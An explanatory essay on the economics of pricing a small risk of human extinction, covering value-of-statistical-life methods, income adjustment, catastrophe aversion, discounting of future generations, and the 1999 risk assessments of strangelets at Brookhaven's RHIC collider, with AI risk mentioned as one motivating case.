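# Pricing a small risk of human extinction: expected-value arguments and what to make of them

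## How a one-in-a-million risk becomes $82 billion

Governments routinely put a money value on small risks to human life. A transport department deciding whether to build a crash barrier has to compare its cost with the deaths it would prevent, and US federal agencies generally value each death prevented at about $10 million. Over the past two decades, economists and legal scholars have applied the same method to human extinction. They multiply the value of a life by the number of people alive and by the probability that all of them die. Much of the recent work concerns advanced AI, but the calculation is the same for an asteroid or an engineered pandemic.

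With $10 million a life, 8.2 billion people and a probability of one in a million, the calculation runs:

$10 million × 8.2 billion × 1/1,000,000 = $82 billion

Each tenfold rise in the probability multiplies the dollar total by ten. The totals in the table come from Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?*, a page on a website that proposes fines for developing dangerous AI. The last column compares them with the $126.3 trillion that the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects for world output in 2026.

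| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected harm | Per person alive | Share of a year's world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,200 | $82 billion | $10 | 0.065% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | $820 billion | $100 | 0.65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | $8.2 trillion | $1,000 | 6.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | $82 trillion | $10,000 | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 82 million | $820 trillion | $100,000 | 650% |

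Using other published figures for the world's population or the value of a life makes little difference to the result. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the population at 8.2 billion in July 2026. *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026), an opinion article from the news agency IPS, puts it at 8.3 billion, which would raise the total from $82 billion to $83 billion. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) valued a life at $9.6 million, and the department's 2025 guidance values it at $13.7 million, according to Extinction Bounties. Those values give totals of $79 billion and $112 billion.

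In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, notes that estimates of the danger from AI range from zero to 20 per cent or more. All the probabilities in the table fall within that range.

The dollar figure also depends on the period the probability covers. A one-in-a-million chance every year comes to about one in 100,000 over ten years, which raises the figure from $82 billion to $820 billion. The literature includes both annual risks and risks over longer periods. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats extinction by AI as a one-time risk over the next decade or so. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, quotes a chance of one in 700,000 *per year* for an asteroid impact that could bring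 civilisation down. Anyone comparing two such numbers has to convert them to the same period first.

### What the figure measures

The total is an expected value: the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $500 has an expected value of $5, although it never pays $5. Expected harm is the same idea for losses, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, in deaths or dollars. For a hazard that kills either everyone or no one,

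expected harm = p × N × V

where p is the probability, N the number of people alive and V the value of a life.

A real hazard may also have lesser outcomes, and each adds its own term to the calculation. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing a million people. The smaller disaster is a hundred times more likely, but it adds only 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion, to the $82 billion from extinction. Because extinction makes up nearly all of the total despite being so unlikely, much of the argument over these figures is about whether a tiny probability should get its full weight.

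The 8,200 expected deaths are a probability-weighted average of two outcomes. There is a one-in-a-million chance that all 8.2 billion people die, and otherwise nobody does. A hazard certain to kill 8,200 random people somewhere in the world would give each person the same one-in-a-million chance of death, so the formula puts the same $82 billion on it. But the two hazards are very different for the world, because there would still be families, countries and later generations after 8,200 scattered deaths. Leigh makes the same distinction in economists' terms, noting that output and population can recover from even a terrible disaster short of extinction, whereas extinction prevents everything that would have followed.

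Chevalier identifies the step where this difference drops out. She points out that using the ordinary value of a life here means assuming that losing everyone is exactly as bad as all the individual losses added together. The assumption has precedents, but she doubts that it matches what societies have been willing to pay. It could make the total too low or too high. Extinction Bounties presents the total as a lower bound because it leaves out future generations, while Chevalier raises the possibility that the public regards extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Calling the total a lower bound is therefore a claim about what extinction would destroy, and someone can reject it while accepting every step of the multiplication.

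The $10 million is a value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death divided by the size of the cut. Economists infer it mainly from the extra wages in dangerous jobs and from spending on safety. In Leigh's example, the VSL is roughly 1,000 times what people would pay to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. A VSL of $10 million therefore means people would pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk, or $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk. The VSL applies to small changes in risk and can't be used to estimate what a particular person would pay to escape certain death.

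### Ten dollars each

The $82 billion total is easiest to understand as that $10 paid by each of the 8.2 billion people alive to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying.

Risk analysts call a one-in-a-million chance of death a micromort. The average American in 2010 faced about 22 micromorts a day from all causes, so a one-in-a-million extinction risk adds about as much to that person's chance of dying as an hour of ordinary life. Ten dollars is a plausible price for eliminating that risk, at least in a rich country. The price is steeper relative to income elsewhere, because the $10 million is a US figure and world output per person is about $15,400 a year, compared with roughly $85,000 in the United States.

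The total is large only because it covers so many people. For a town of 10,000, the same risk comes to $100,000. For the 342.6 million people the U.S. Census Bureau counts in the United States, it comes to $3.4 billion, and for the whole world, $82 billion. Each person's risk is the same in all three cases.

Further down the table, at a risk of one in a hundred, each person's share reaches $100,000. Jones starts from this case. In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he works it through for a single person: if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of losing it is worth 1% of that. This is more than a year of US output per head, but Jones answers that income arrives every year, while the payment would protect all of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger falls somewhere in the next 10 to 20 years, the payment is equivalent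 to something like 5 to 10% of income a year, which is a heavy tax but lighter than some that rich countries already have.

Charging the whole amount to a single person or company does look absurd. Extinction Bounties, which calculated the totals in order to set fines, concedes that they are far too large to impose on people or even on entire companies. At a risk of one in a thousand, the fine would be $82 trillion, about two-thirds of what the world produces in a year, and no company has that much. For a one-in-a-million risk, the same loss amounts to $10 for each person who might die and $82 billion for whoever is responsible for the risk to all of them.

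Economists call a loss of this kind an externality, meaning a cost that an activity puts on people who have no say in it and receive no payment for it. Factory smoke is the textbook case, and Leigh calls extinction "the last externality". At $10 per person, a laboratory with 1,000 staff whose work carries a one-in-a-million risk bears only $10,000 of the expected harm, and the rest of the $82 billion falls on everybody else. If the work earns the laboratory a few million dollars, it will look well worth doing, even to staff who fully understand the risk to their own lives. Leigh says much the same of firms and states that develop frontier technologies, which capture much of the gain and bear only a fraction of the danger.

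### Spending, permission and fines

People use the figure for three different decisions: what to spend on preventing the disaster, whether to permit an activity that might cause it, and what to charge or fine whoever creates the risk. Reusing the number from one decision in another without changing it generally leads to mistakes, because the number has to meet different requirements in each.

How much to spend on reducing a risk depends on how much the spending would lower its probability. Removing a one-in-a-million risk completely is worth $82 billion, so a programme that removed a quarter of the risk would be worth $20.5 billion, and one that removed none of it would be worth nothing, however frightening the danger. Jones accordingly adjusts his willingness-to-pay figure for the effectiveness of the spending. In his model, the best amount to spend is zero essentially when the risk is low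 and the way of reducing it is ineffective. The calculation doesn't depend on who is to blame, so it works as well for an asteroid as for a company. The budget-holder must also decide whose lives to count. A US government that counted only Americans would spend at most $3.4 billion, although, as Chevalier observes, one nation cannot keep the benefits of preventing extinction to itself. Underestimating the harm does little to weaken the case for a particular programme if the underestimate already exceeds the programme's cost.

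Deciding whether to permit a risky activity also means counting its benefits. Suppose an experiment would bring the world $100 billion. At a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, it passes a simple cost-benefit test by $18 billion, but at one in 100,000 it fails by $720 billion. A tenfold change in the probability can therefore reverse the result, and nobody knows how to measure that probability well. In a 2024 paper, Jones supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone, and asked how much risk would be worth taking. He found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality, because there would then be lives on both sides of the comparison. Leigh cites another model, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner. In some versions of it, people would prefer that nobody developed transformative AI.

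A lower bound on the harm is also less useful to a regulator than to a budget-holder. If even the lower bound exceeds the benefit, the regulator has good grounds to refuse. The regulator learns much less from a lower bound that falls short of the benefit, because the full harm might still exceed it.

A firm's charge or fine should be based on the risk that the firm itself added. If ten companies pursue the same dangerous technology and together create a one-in-a-million risk, charging each of them $82 billion would collect ten times the expected harm. If they contributed equally, each would owe $8.2 billion. A fine must also account for offenders who are not caught. Extinction Bounties uses a rule from the economist Robin Hanson that sets the fine at the expected harm divided by the chance of detection. A firm that added a one-in-a-million risk and had a 50% chance of being caught would therefore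 be fined $164 billion.

The effect of a fine is also limited by what the offender can lose. A company with $1 billion loses the same $1 billion whether the fine is $82 billion or $82 trillion. In contrast, a government can fund prevention from the taxes of millions of people, and a regulator can refuse a permit without collecting any money.

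## Putting a money value on everyone alive

The $82 billion total uses a value of a life estimated from people facing small risks to themselves, mostly at work. Extinction would also kill people in much poorer countries, kill everyone at once, and prevent later generations from existing. How an analyst handles each of these differences can change the total a great deal.

### Wages and surveys

Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe jobs that need similar skills. Economists compare pay and death rates across many workers, control statistically for other features of the job, and work out how much extra pay goes with the extra risk. According to the economist W. Kip Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, the average US worker has about a 1-in-25,000 chance of dying from the job in a given year and earns about $360 a year for running that risk. Dividing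 the pay by the risk gives the VSL:

$360 ÷ (1/25,000) = $9 million

In other words, 25,000 such workers collect $9 million a year between them, and on average one of them dies.

That $9 million is an average over very different people. Workers in high-risk jobs have a VSL far below it, and some in low-risk jobs have a VSL of $20 million or more, presumably because people who worry less about danger are more willing to take dangerous work. Estimates from other kinds of evidence vary too. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) cites a study of airbags and used-car prices that put the VSL at $9 million to $11 million, and a study of soldiers' re-enlistment decisions that put it at only $3 million to $4 million.

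The alternative is to ask people directly. The US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. If 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their risk of dying next year by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Viscusi notes that Britain relies mainly on surveys because its labour-market estimates have been unstable. Surveys can also cover risks that no job carries, but the answers are hypothetical, since respondents don't actually have to pay.

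Before VSL became standard, US regulators valued a death by the lost earnings and medical costs it caused. In a 1982 dispute over a workplace safety rule, Viscusi replaced this "cost of death" with a VSL of $3 million, about ten times higher, and the rule passed a cost-benefit test it had previously failed. The older method would shrink the extinction total by a similar factor. But because it measures lost output, it would assign almost no value to a retired person with no earnings.

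### What US agencies use in 2026

The round figure of $10 million is now somewhat low. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. The department has used the same method since 2013, and the increase from $9.1 million for 2012 comes from inflation and rising real incomes. Aaron Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services' central value as $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. The EPA still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of the analysis.

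The US government changed some related rules in 2025 and 2026. In February 2025 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the 2023 edition of Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on cost-benefit analysis, and restored the 2003 edition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the 2003 edition notes academic estimates of $1 million to $10 million a life and leaves the choice to each agency, so the switch had no direct effect on the VSL. It matters more for future generations, because the two editions differ on how much to discount later benefits.

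The Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted a more unusual policy in 2024, when it issued guidance that doubled the VSL for anyone under 18, to about $26 million, for use in sensitivity tests. It withdrew the guidance in a Federal Register notice (2026), partly because the evidence came from only four surveys, and returned to one value for all ages.

The EPA made the most disputed change in January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its past estimates had suggested more certainty than it had. The agency will still count the reductions in emissions, as Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains, and the Clean Air Act does not itself require a dollar figure. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply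 that the EPA had published uncertainty ranges for decades and still puts dollar figures on industry's costs, which are also uncertain. Anyone who accepts the EPA's reasoning should be even warier of a dollar figure for extinction, although the greatest uncertainty in that case is about the probability.

### One value for every country, or one for each income

The simplest world total applies a US value of a statistical life (VSL) to everyone, but people with less money pay less for safety. Viscusi cites studies with a median VSL of about $1.4 million in India and $7 million in the United States, in 2000 dollars.

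Economists adjust for this with the income elasticity of VSL, the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, someone with a tenth of the income has a tenth of the VSL. World output per person is about 18% of the US figure, so a US value of $10 million becomes a world average of $1.8 million. The total for a one-in-a-million risk falls from $82 billion to about $15 billion.

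Viscusi gives a range of 0.5 to over 1.0 for the elasticity among US workers. At 0.5, a person on the world's average income would have a VSL of $4.3 million, and the total would be about $35 billion. That total is somewhat too high, because incomes are unequal and, with an elasticity below 1, the average VSL is lower than the VSL of someone on the average income. Martin and Pindyck also cite theoretical work by Louis Kaplow showing that such low elasticities are inconsistent with the aversion to risk that economists usually infer from financial markets. Kearsley uses an elasticity of 1 to project the US value forward as earnings grow, which makes the $15 billion a reasonable central figure for an income-adjusted total.

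Whether to adjust the value of a statistical life for income is partly an ethical question. Governments rarely do so among their own citizens. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, note that political resistance ruled out a higher value even for airline passengers, a richer group who would have both paid for the safety rule and benefited from it. Using a single value for the whole world extends the same practice across borders.

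Which value to use depends largely on who is paying. If people in a poor country have to fund the protection themselves, using a US value would make them buy more safety than they want and leave them less money for food or schooling. If a company in a rich country creates the risk, using the income-adjusted value makes it cheaper to endanger poor people than rich ones, and the victims' poverty seems a bad reason to charge the company less.

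A compromise is to adjust for income and then give extra weight to each dollar that a poor person gains or loses. The 2023 edition of Circular A-4 recommended weights of this kind, as Xie describes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. If a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, a dollar for the average person in the world counts 5.5 times as much as a dollar for the average American. Multiplying $1.8 million by 5.5 gives about $10 million, so with these weights and an elasticity of 1, the compromise gives the same $82 billion as before.

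### Small risks and large ones

Multiplying a VSL of $10 million by 8.2 billion people gives $82,000 trillion, about 650 years of world output. Nobody could pay that, and no one's behaviour suggests they would. Martin and Pindyck warn that applying a VSL to a country's whole population can easily give a total greater than the value of its next 40 years of output. The VSL is a rate for small changes in risk, and people would run out of money long before they had bought a million micromorts of safety at that rate.

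A simple model shows where the rate stops being constant. Martin and Pindyck put an American's lifetime consumption at about $1.6 million and use a VSL of seven times that, or $11.2 million. The model treats the $1.6 million as one unit of wealth and sets a person's wellbeing at −1/w, where w is their wealth. In this standard formula, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Wellbeing is then −1 in normal life, and a VSL of seven times wealth implies that death lowers it by 7, to −8.

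Someone facing a probability p of death would pay x to remove it, where

−1/(1 − x) = −(1 − p) − 8p, so x = 7p/(1 + 7p)

The same person might instead be offered money to take on the risk. If the money is of no use to them once they are dead, the least they would accept is y, where

−(1 − p)/(1 + y) − 8p = −1, so y = 7p/(1 − 8p)

Converting both answers back into dollars gives:

| Risk of death | Most the person would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
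|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $11.20 | $11.20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $11,122 | $11,290 |
| 1 in 100 | $104,673 | $121,739 |
| 1 in 10 | $658,824 | $5.6 million |
| Certain death | $1.4 million | No amount is enough |

For risks up to about 1 in 1,000, multiplying the VSL by the risk gives almost exactly the right price. At 1 in 100 the person would pay about 7% less than that product, and at 1 in 10 about 41% less. The EPA describes the risk reductions from its rules as ranging up to 1 in 1,000 a year, so it uses the VSL in the range where the multiplication is accurate.

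The size of the drop depends on the model. Martin and Pindyck cite a study by Julien Hugonnier and colleagues, based on health and insurance spending by about 8,000 people. It found a VSL of $8.4 million but a willingness to pay only $447,000 to escape certain death, a nineteenfold difference compared with eightfold in the table.

Poorer people reach the limit sooner if an analyst values their lives at the US figure. At that figure, a 1-in-100 risk comes to $100,000 each, which is six and a half years of output for the average person in the world.

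Extrapolating to smaller risks is also a problem. Most wage data concern risks of around 1 in 25,000, which is 40 times larger than one in a million. The VSL method assumes that people would pay exactly a fortieth as much to remove the smaller risk, but they may ignore it completely. The American judge Richard Posner used only $50,000 a life for a very unlikely disaster, which would cut the $82 billion to $410 million.

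A high risk from other causes also raises the VSL, because people who will probably die anyway have less reason to save their money, which economists call the "dead-anyway" effect. For someone who already has a 20% chance of dying, and whose money would be useless to them after death, the standard formula raises a $10 million VSL to $12.5 million. People who put the danger from AI that high should therefore value each further cut in risk somewhat more.

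### Paying for safety and accepting danger

Willingness to pay cannot exceed what a person has, but willingness to accept can, and in the model it becomes infinite when the risk of death reaches 1 in 8. Unlimited wealth would raise the person's wellbeing only from −1 to 0, a gain of 1, while death would lower it by 7. At a risk of 1 in 8, survival is seven times as likely as death, so the expected gain from unlimited wealth exactly offsets the expected loss, and no finite sum is enough.

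Willingness to pay and willingness to accept suit different situations. If an asteroid threatens the Earth, nobody has imposed the risk, and it makes sense to ask what people would pay to remove it. If a company wants to run a dangerous experiment, and the public has a right not to take part, the company should ask what payment people would accept to bear the risk. Using willingness to pay in that case treats the company as already having the right to endanger everyone, so that the public would have to pay it not to run the experiment.

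At one in a million, this makes no practical difference in the model. Viscusi reports a real-world check on small risks, which found no statistically significant difference in VSL between workers who moved to riskier jobs and those who moved to safer ones.

Willingness to accept is also hard to add up across the whole world, because some people might refuse to sell their consent to a risk of human extinction at any price. They might think it wrong, or care more about their grandchildren than about money. If even one of the world's 8.2 billion people has an infinite price, the total is infinite. Any finite total therefore has to leave such people out or replace their answers with an average, so it can't represent everyone's actual consent.

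### Eight billion deaths at once

A hundred people dying in a plane crash gets far more attention than a hundred people dying of heart attacks in different towns. Adler and colleagues call a similar preference "catastrophe aversion": when the expected number of deaths is the same, it is better to reduce the chance of many people dying together. Conventional cost-benefit analysis can't reflect this preference because it adds up separate individual losses. Adler and colleagues also tested three common ways of adding up a society's wellbeing, including two that give priority to the worse off, and found no catastrophe aversion in any of them.

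Deaths in a single catastrophe count for more than the same number of separate deaths if the analyst first adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a curve under which each further loss to the total matters more than the last. Even a slight curve can have a large effect. Suppose one death does $10 million of harm, but each doubling of the death toll multiplies the harm by 2.14 instead of 2. The deaths of 8.2 billion people would then be about ten times as bad as 8.2 billion separate deaths, and the $82 billion would become roughly $800 billion.

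The 2.14 is invented, and wage data can't provide a better number, because when a worker dies on the job, everyone else normally survives. If the public cares less about extinction than the sum implies, as Chevalier suggests it may, the multiplier would have to be below 2.

Surveys offer some indirect evidence that the sum is too low. According to the EPA, many studies find that people will pay more for a measure that protects others as well as themselves. A miner's extra wages mostly reflect the danger to the miner, but extinction would also kill the miner's children. If people would pay for their families' safety on top of their own, a VSL taken from wages misses part of what they would pay to prevent extinction.

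Martin and Pindyck instead convert mass deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. In one version of their model, a pandemic that kills 5% of the population, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza, is as bad as a permanent 26% fall in everyone's consumption. They estimate that society should be willing to permanently give up more than 10% of its consumption to avert future pandemics.

Martin and Pindyck's conversion of deaths into lost consumption does not work for extinction. With a death toll of 100%, the formula gives a consumption loss of 87.5%, which would make a world where everyone survives on a tenth of their former income worse than a world with nobody in it. Most people would surely disagree. Martin and Pindyck designed the model for disasters with survivors, and they assume that a dead person's wealth passes to someone else, which is impossible if everyone dies.

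Their work does show why separate figures for AI, pandemics and nuclear war can't simply be added together. If society would give up 10% of its consumption to remove one threat and 20% to remove another, it would give up less than 28% to remove both. People would also pay more to remove one threat when they face another.

### People who do not exist yet

The figures so far cover only the 8.2 billion people alive today. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and Leigh suggests in his Australian Treasury lecture that trillions more could be born. He also cites a far larger estimate by Toby Newberry, of a billion billion future people for every person who has ever lived, or about 10²⁹ in all.

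Philosophers have long disagreed about whether their absence would be a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. Extinction is then terrible because it harms the living, and the figure stays at $82 billion. On the total view, what matters is the sum of wellbeing, so extinction also destroys the value of every good life that would have followed.

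Leigh leans towards the total view, saying it is hard to believe that extra lives worth living have no moral value. He acknowledges that the view has its own difficulties. The best known is that it can imply that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes. Martin and Pindyck see no consensus on the question and leave it open.

Even someone who holds the total view needs a separate argument for pricing a future life at $10 million. VSL measures what living people give up to stay alive, and people who haven't been born make no such choices, so the $10 million used below is an assumption.

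Economists usually give future benefits less weight by applying a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit shrinks for each year of delay. The table shows the total for a one-in-a-million risk at each rate, if the population stays at 8.2 billion indefinitely, with 100 million births a year and everyone living to 82.

| Discount rate | Lives in 500 years that equal one life today | Future lives, after discounting | Total, including people now alive |
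|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 billion | 2 billion | $102 billion |
| 3% | 2.6 million | 3.3 billion | $115 billion |
| 1% | 145 | 10 billion | $182 billion |
| 0%, for a million years | 1 | 100 trillion | $1,000 trillion |

At a discount rate of 3% or 5%, counting all future people adds less than half to the value of the people alive now. Without discounting, the present population is a negligible part of the total. Newberry's estimate would raise the undiscounted total to 10³⁰ dollars, which is too large to be useful for setting a budget.

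Leigh considers discount rates of 3 to 5% sensible for income but not for lives. A 5% rate implies that Christopher Columbus was worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. Under the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, which is again in force, agencies use 3% and 7%. The 2023 edition's default was 2%. In the same example, the total would be $132 billion at 2% and $96 billion at 7%.

One good reason to discount future lives is that those people may never be born. Leigh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1-in-6 chance of extinction over the next century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity could expect to last about 550 more years, with some 55 billion further births. Counting all those lives without a discount would bring the total to about $630 billion. The quadrillion-dollar figures depend on humanity getting through the present danger and then becoming much safer.

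Rising incomes reduce the effect of discounting. Kearsley puts growth in the US VSL at about 1.1% a year after inflation. If the value of a future life grew at that rate for ever, a 3% discount rate would be equivalent to a 1.9% rate without growth, and the total would be about $135 billion. With a 1% discount rate, the value of a future life would grow faster than discounting reduced it, so the total would be infinite unless humanity's future were finite.

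### How far the total can move

The table below gives totals for a one-in-a-million risk, using both the health department's range of values and the round figure of $10 million. The totals exclude future people, and the last column assumes an income elasticity of 1.

| US value of a life | Same value worldwide | Adjusted to world income |
|---|---|---|
| $6.6 million | $54 billion | $10 billion |
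| $10 million | $82 billion | $15 billion |
| $14.1 million | $116 billion | $21 billion |
| $21.5 million | $176 billion | $32 billion |

A fair range for the people now alive is therefore $10 billion to $176 billion. Adjusting for income changes the figure by a factor of 5.5, and using the health department's high estimate instead of its low one raises it by a factor of a little over three. Catastrophe aversion could matter more than either, but nobody has measured it for a disaster of this kind. Counting future people has by far the largest effect. Including a million years of them without discounting multiplies the $82 billion by about 12,000.

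## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

The probability of extinction can change the total by a factor of thousands or even millions, far more than the value placed on a life can. Nobody can estimate this probability by counting past human extinctions.

Sometimes people repeat a probability that nobody calculated. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their analysis gave strong physical reasons why it could not, but contained no probability. Yet the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent later asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, about the figure. Kent's *A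 critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) reports that Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". At today's population and $10 million a life, a three-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $246 billion.

Physicists made a more serious attempt in 1999, for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island.

### The strangelet scare

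Shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began smashing gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light, some people worried that it might create black holes. In a letter in *Scientific American*, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the idea but mentioned another possible disaster, involving particles called strangelets. He called that "not plausible" too, but his letter set off a wave of media inquiries, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article. The laboratory's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

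Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. Some physicists have speculated that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A strangelet is a small lump of this "strange matter". A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because electrons would surround it and shield it from other nuclei, as in an ordinary atom. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a nearby nucleus. This would make its charge positive, but it could then capture electrons until it became negative again, and absorb another nucleus.

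Nobody knows for certain that this growth has a limit. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz calculated in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), a study from the European laboratory CERN, that a strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might then consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the Brookhaven panel (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) set out four conditions for such a disaster. Large lumps of strange matter would have to be stable, small ones (strangelets) would have to last long enough to start growing, their preferred charge would have to be negative, and a collision would have to produce one. The panel thought each condition unlikely. Searches had found no strange matter, theory suggested that small lumps would fall apart, and the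 most stable form very probably had a positive charge. Making a cold, dense strangelet in a hot collision would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Under one model that the panel considered generous, the chance of producing a typical dangerous strangelet during RHIC's planned ten years was about 2 in 10³⁵.

### What the Moon's survival proves

Those arguments depend on theory, so the panel also looked for evidence that depended on it less. Cosmic rays, which are fast-moving nuclei from space, have hit the Moon for about five billion years. Iron nuclei have struck iron in the lunar surface about 10²⁸ times at energies at least as high as those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

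To turn this into a bound, let p be the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet. The expected number on the Moon is then 10²⁸ × p. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would usually be moving fast, and would probably break up before it came to rest. The panel allowed for this by dividing the number by a million, which leaves 10²² × p. Since the Moon is still there, p is unlikely to be much above 1 in 10²². RHIC's planners expected 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years, so the bound on the total risk is:

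2 × 10¹¹ × 1/10²² = 2 in 100 billion

The result depends heavily on which lunar collisions count as similar to RHIC's. The table gives the panel's four cases, with the expected deaths in each if the risk equaled the upper bound. The figures are based on the world population at the time, 6 billion, and a value of $10 million per life.

| Collisions on the Moon | Number in five billion years | Highest risk over RHIC's ten years | Expected deaths | Expected harm |
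|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 | $1.2 million |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 2 in a million | 12,000 | $120 billion |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | $600 billion |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | No useful bound | – | – |

The more closely collisions on the Moon resemble RHIC's, the rarer they are and the weaker the evidence from the Moon's survival. The panel gave most weight to the first case because it believed that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was a reasonable substitute for gold.

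Even these bounds are weaker than they look. In a note added in 2015, Kent points out that they correspond to one expected strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. At that rate, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is not strong evidence that the risk is lower. Requiring 95% confidence would triple every bound.

Dar and colleagues at CERN found a different problem with using the Moon as evidence. RHIC's beams met head-on, so a strangelet might come out nearly at rest, whereas one made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon might always be travelling fast enough to break up. They therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in the gas that forms stars, and would later destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. Dar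 and colleagues used that rate to derive a limit on the risk of 2 in a billion per year of RHIC's operation, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

This argument also has a loophole, because a strangelet that lasted a fraction of a second could decay harmlessly in space, long before a star formed, yet still have time to start growing inside the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues concede that no purely empirical limit is fully satisfactory under worst-case assumptions, but they consider those assumptions contrived and rely on theory instead.

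RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). The Earth's survival is weak evidence about which bound was right, since the Earth would almost certainly have survived even a 1-in-100,000 risk. WSHU (2026), a local radio station, reports a total of more than 300 trillion collisions, about 1,500 times the number of gold collisions in the safety calculations. Some of them involved lighter nuclei, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but a bound calculated for a planned run may not cover everything the machine later does.

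### Kent's 120 deaths

The CERN team described its limit as safe and stringent, and said RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent showed that this was a mistake. At a risk of 2 in a billion a year, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years is one, which means a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The bound shows only that the disaster would be unlikely early in that period.

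His main objection concerns the planned ten years:

2/100,000,000 × 6 billion people = 120 expected deaths

In the 2002 version of the paper, Kent argues that the US government would surely have refused to let RHIC run if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Risk analysts usually assume that people are risk-averse, which makes a gamble with 120 expected deaths at least as bad as 120 certain ones. A risk as high as the CERN bound would therefore have been unacceptable too.

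Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN team, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. That objection would be fair if Kent had been predicting 120 deaths, but he accepts that the true risk may be zero. He was testing whether the bound could justify the experiment *on its own*. A bound is the largest risk that the evidence doesn't rule out, so it can justify the experiment only if a risk that large would be acceptable. At $10 million a life, 120 deaths come to $1.2 billion, which is a ceiling on the expected harm and a poor estimate of it.

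The Brookhaven panel had made a similar mistake. According to Kent, the first version of its report said that even bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and the panel removed the phrase after he objected. He suspects that the panel had misread its own numbers. If RHIC were nearly certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon would have received about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would be unimaginably small. But if RHIC's risk were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have received only about one, and would have survived more than a third of the time. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster but only weak evidence against a small chance of it.

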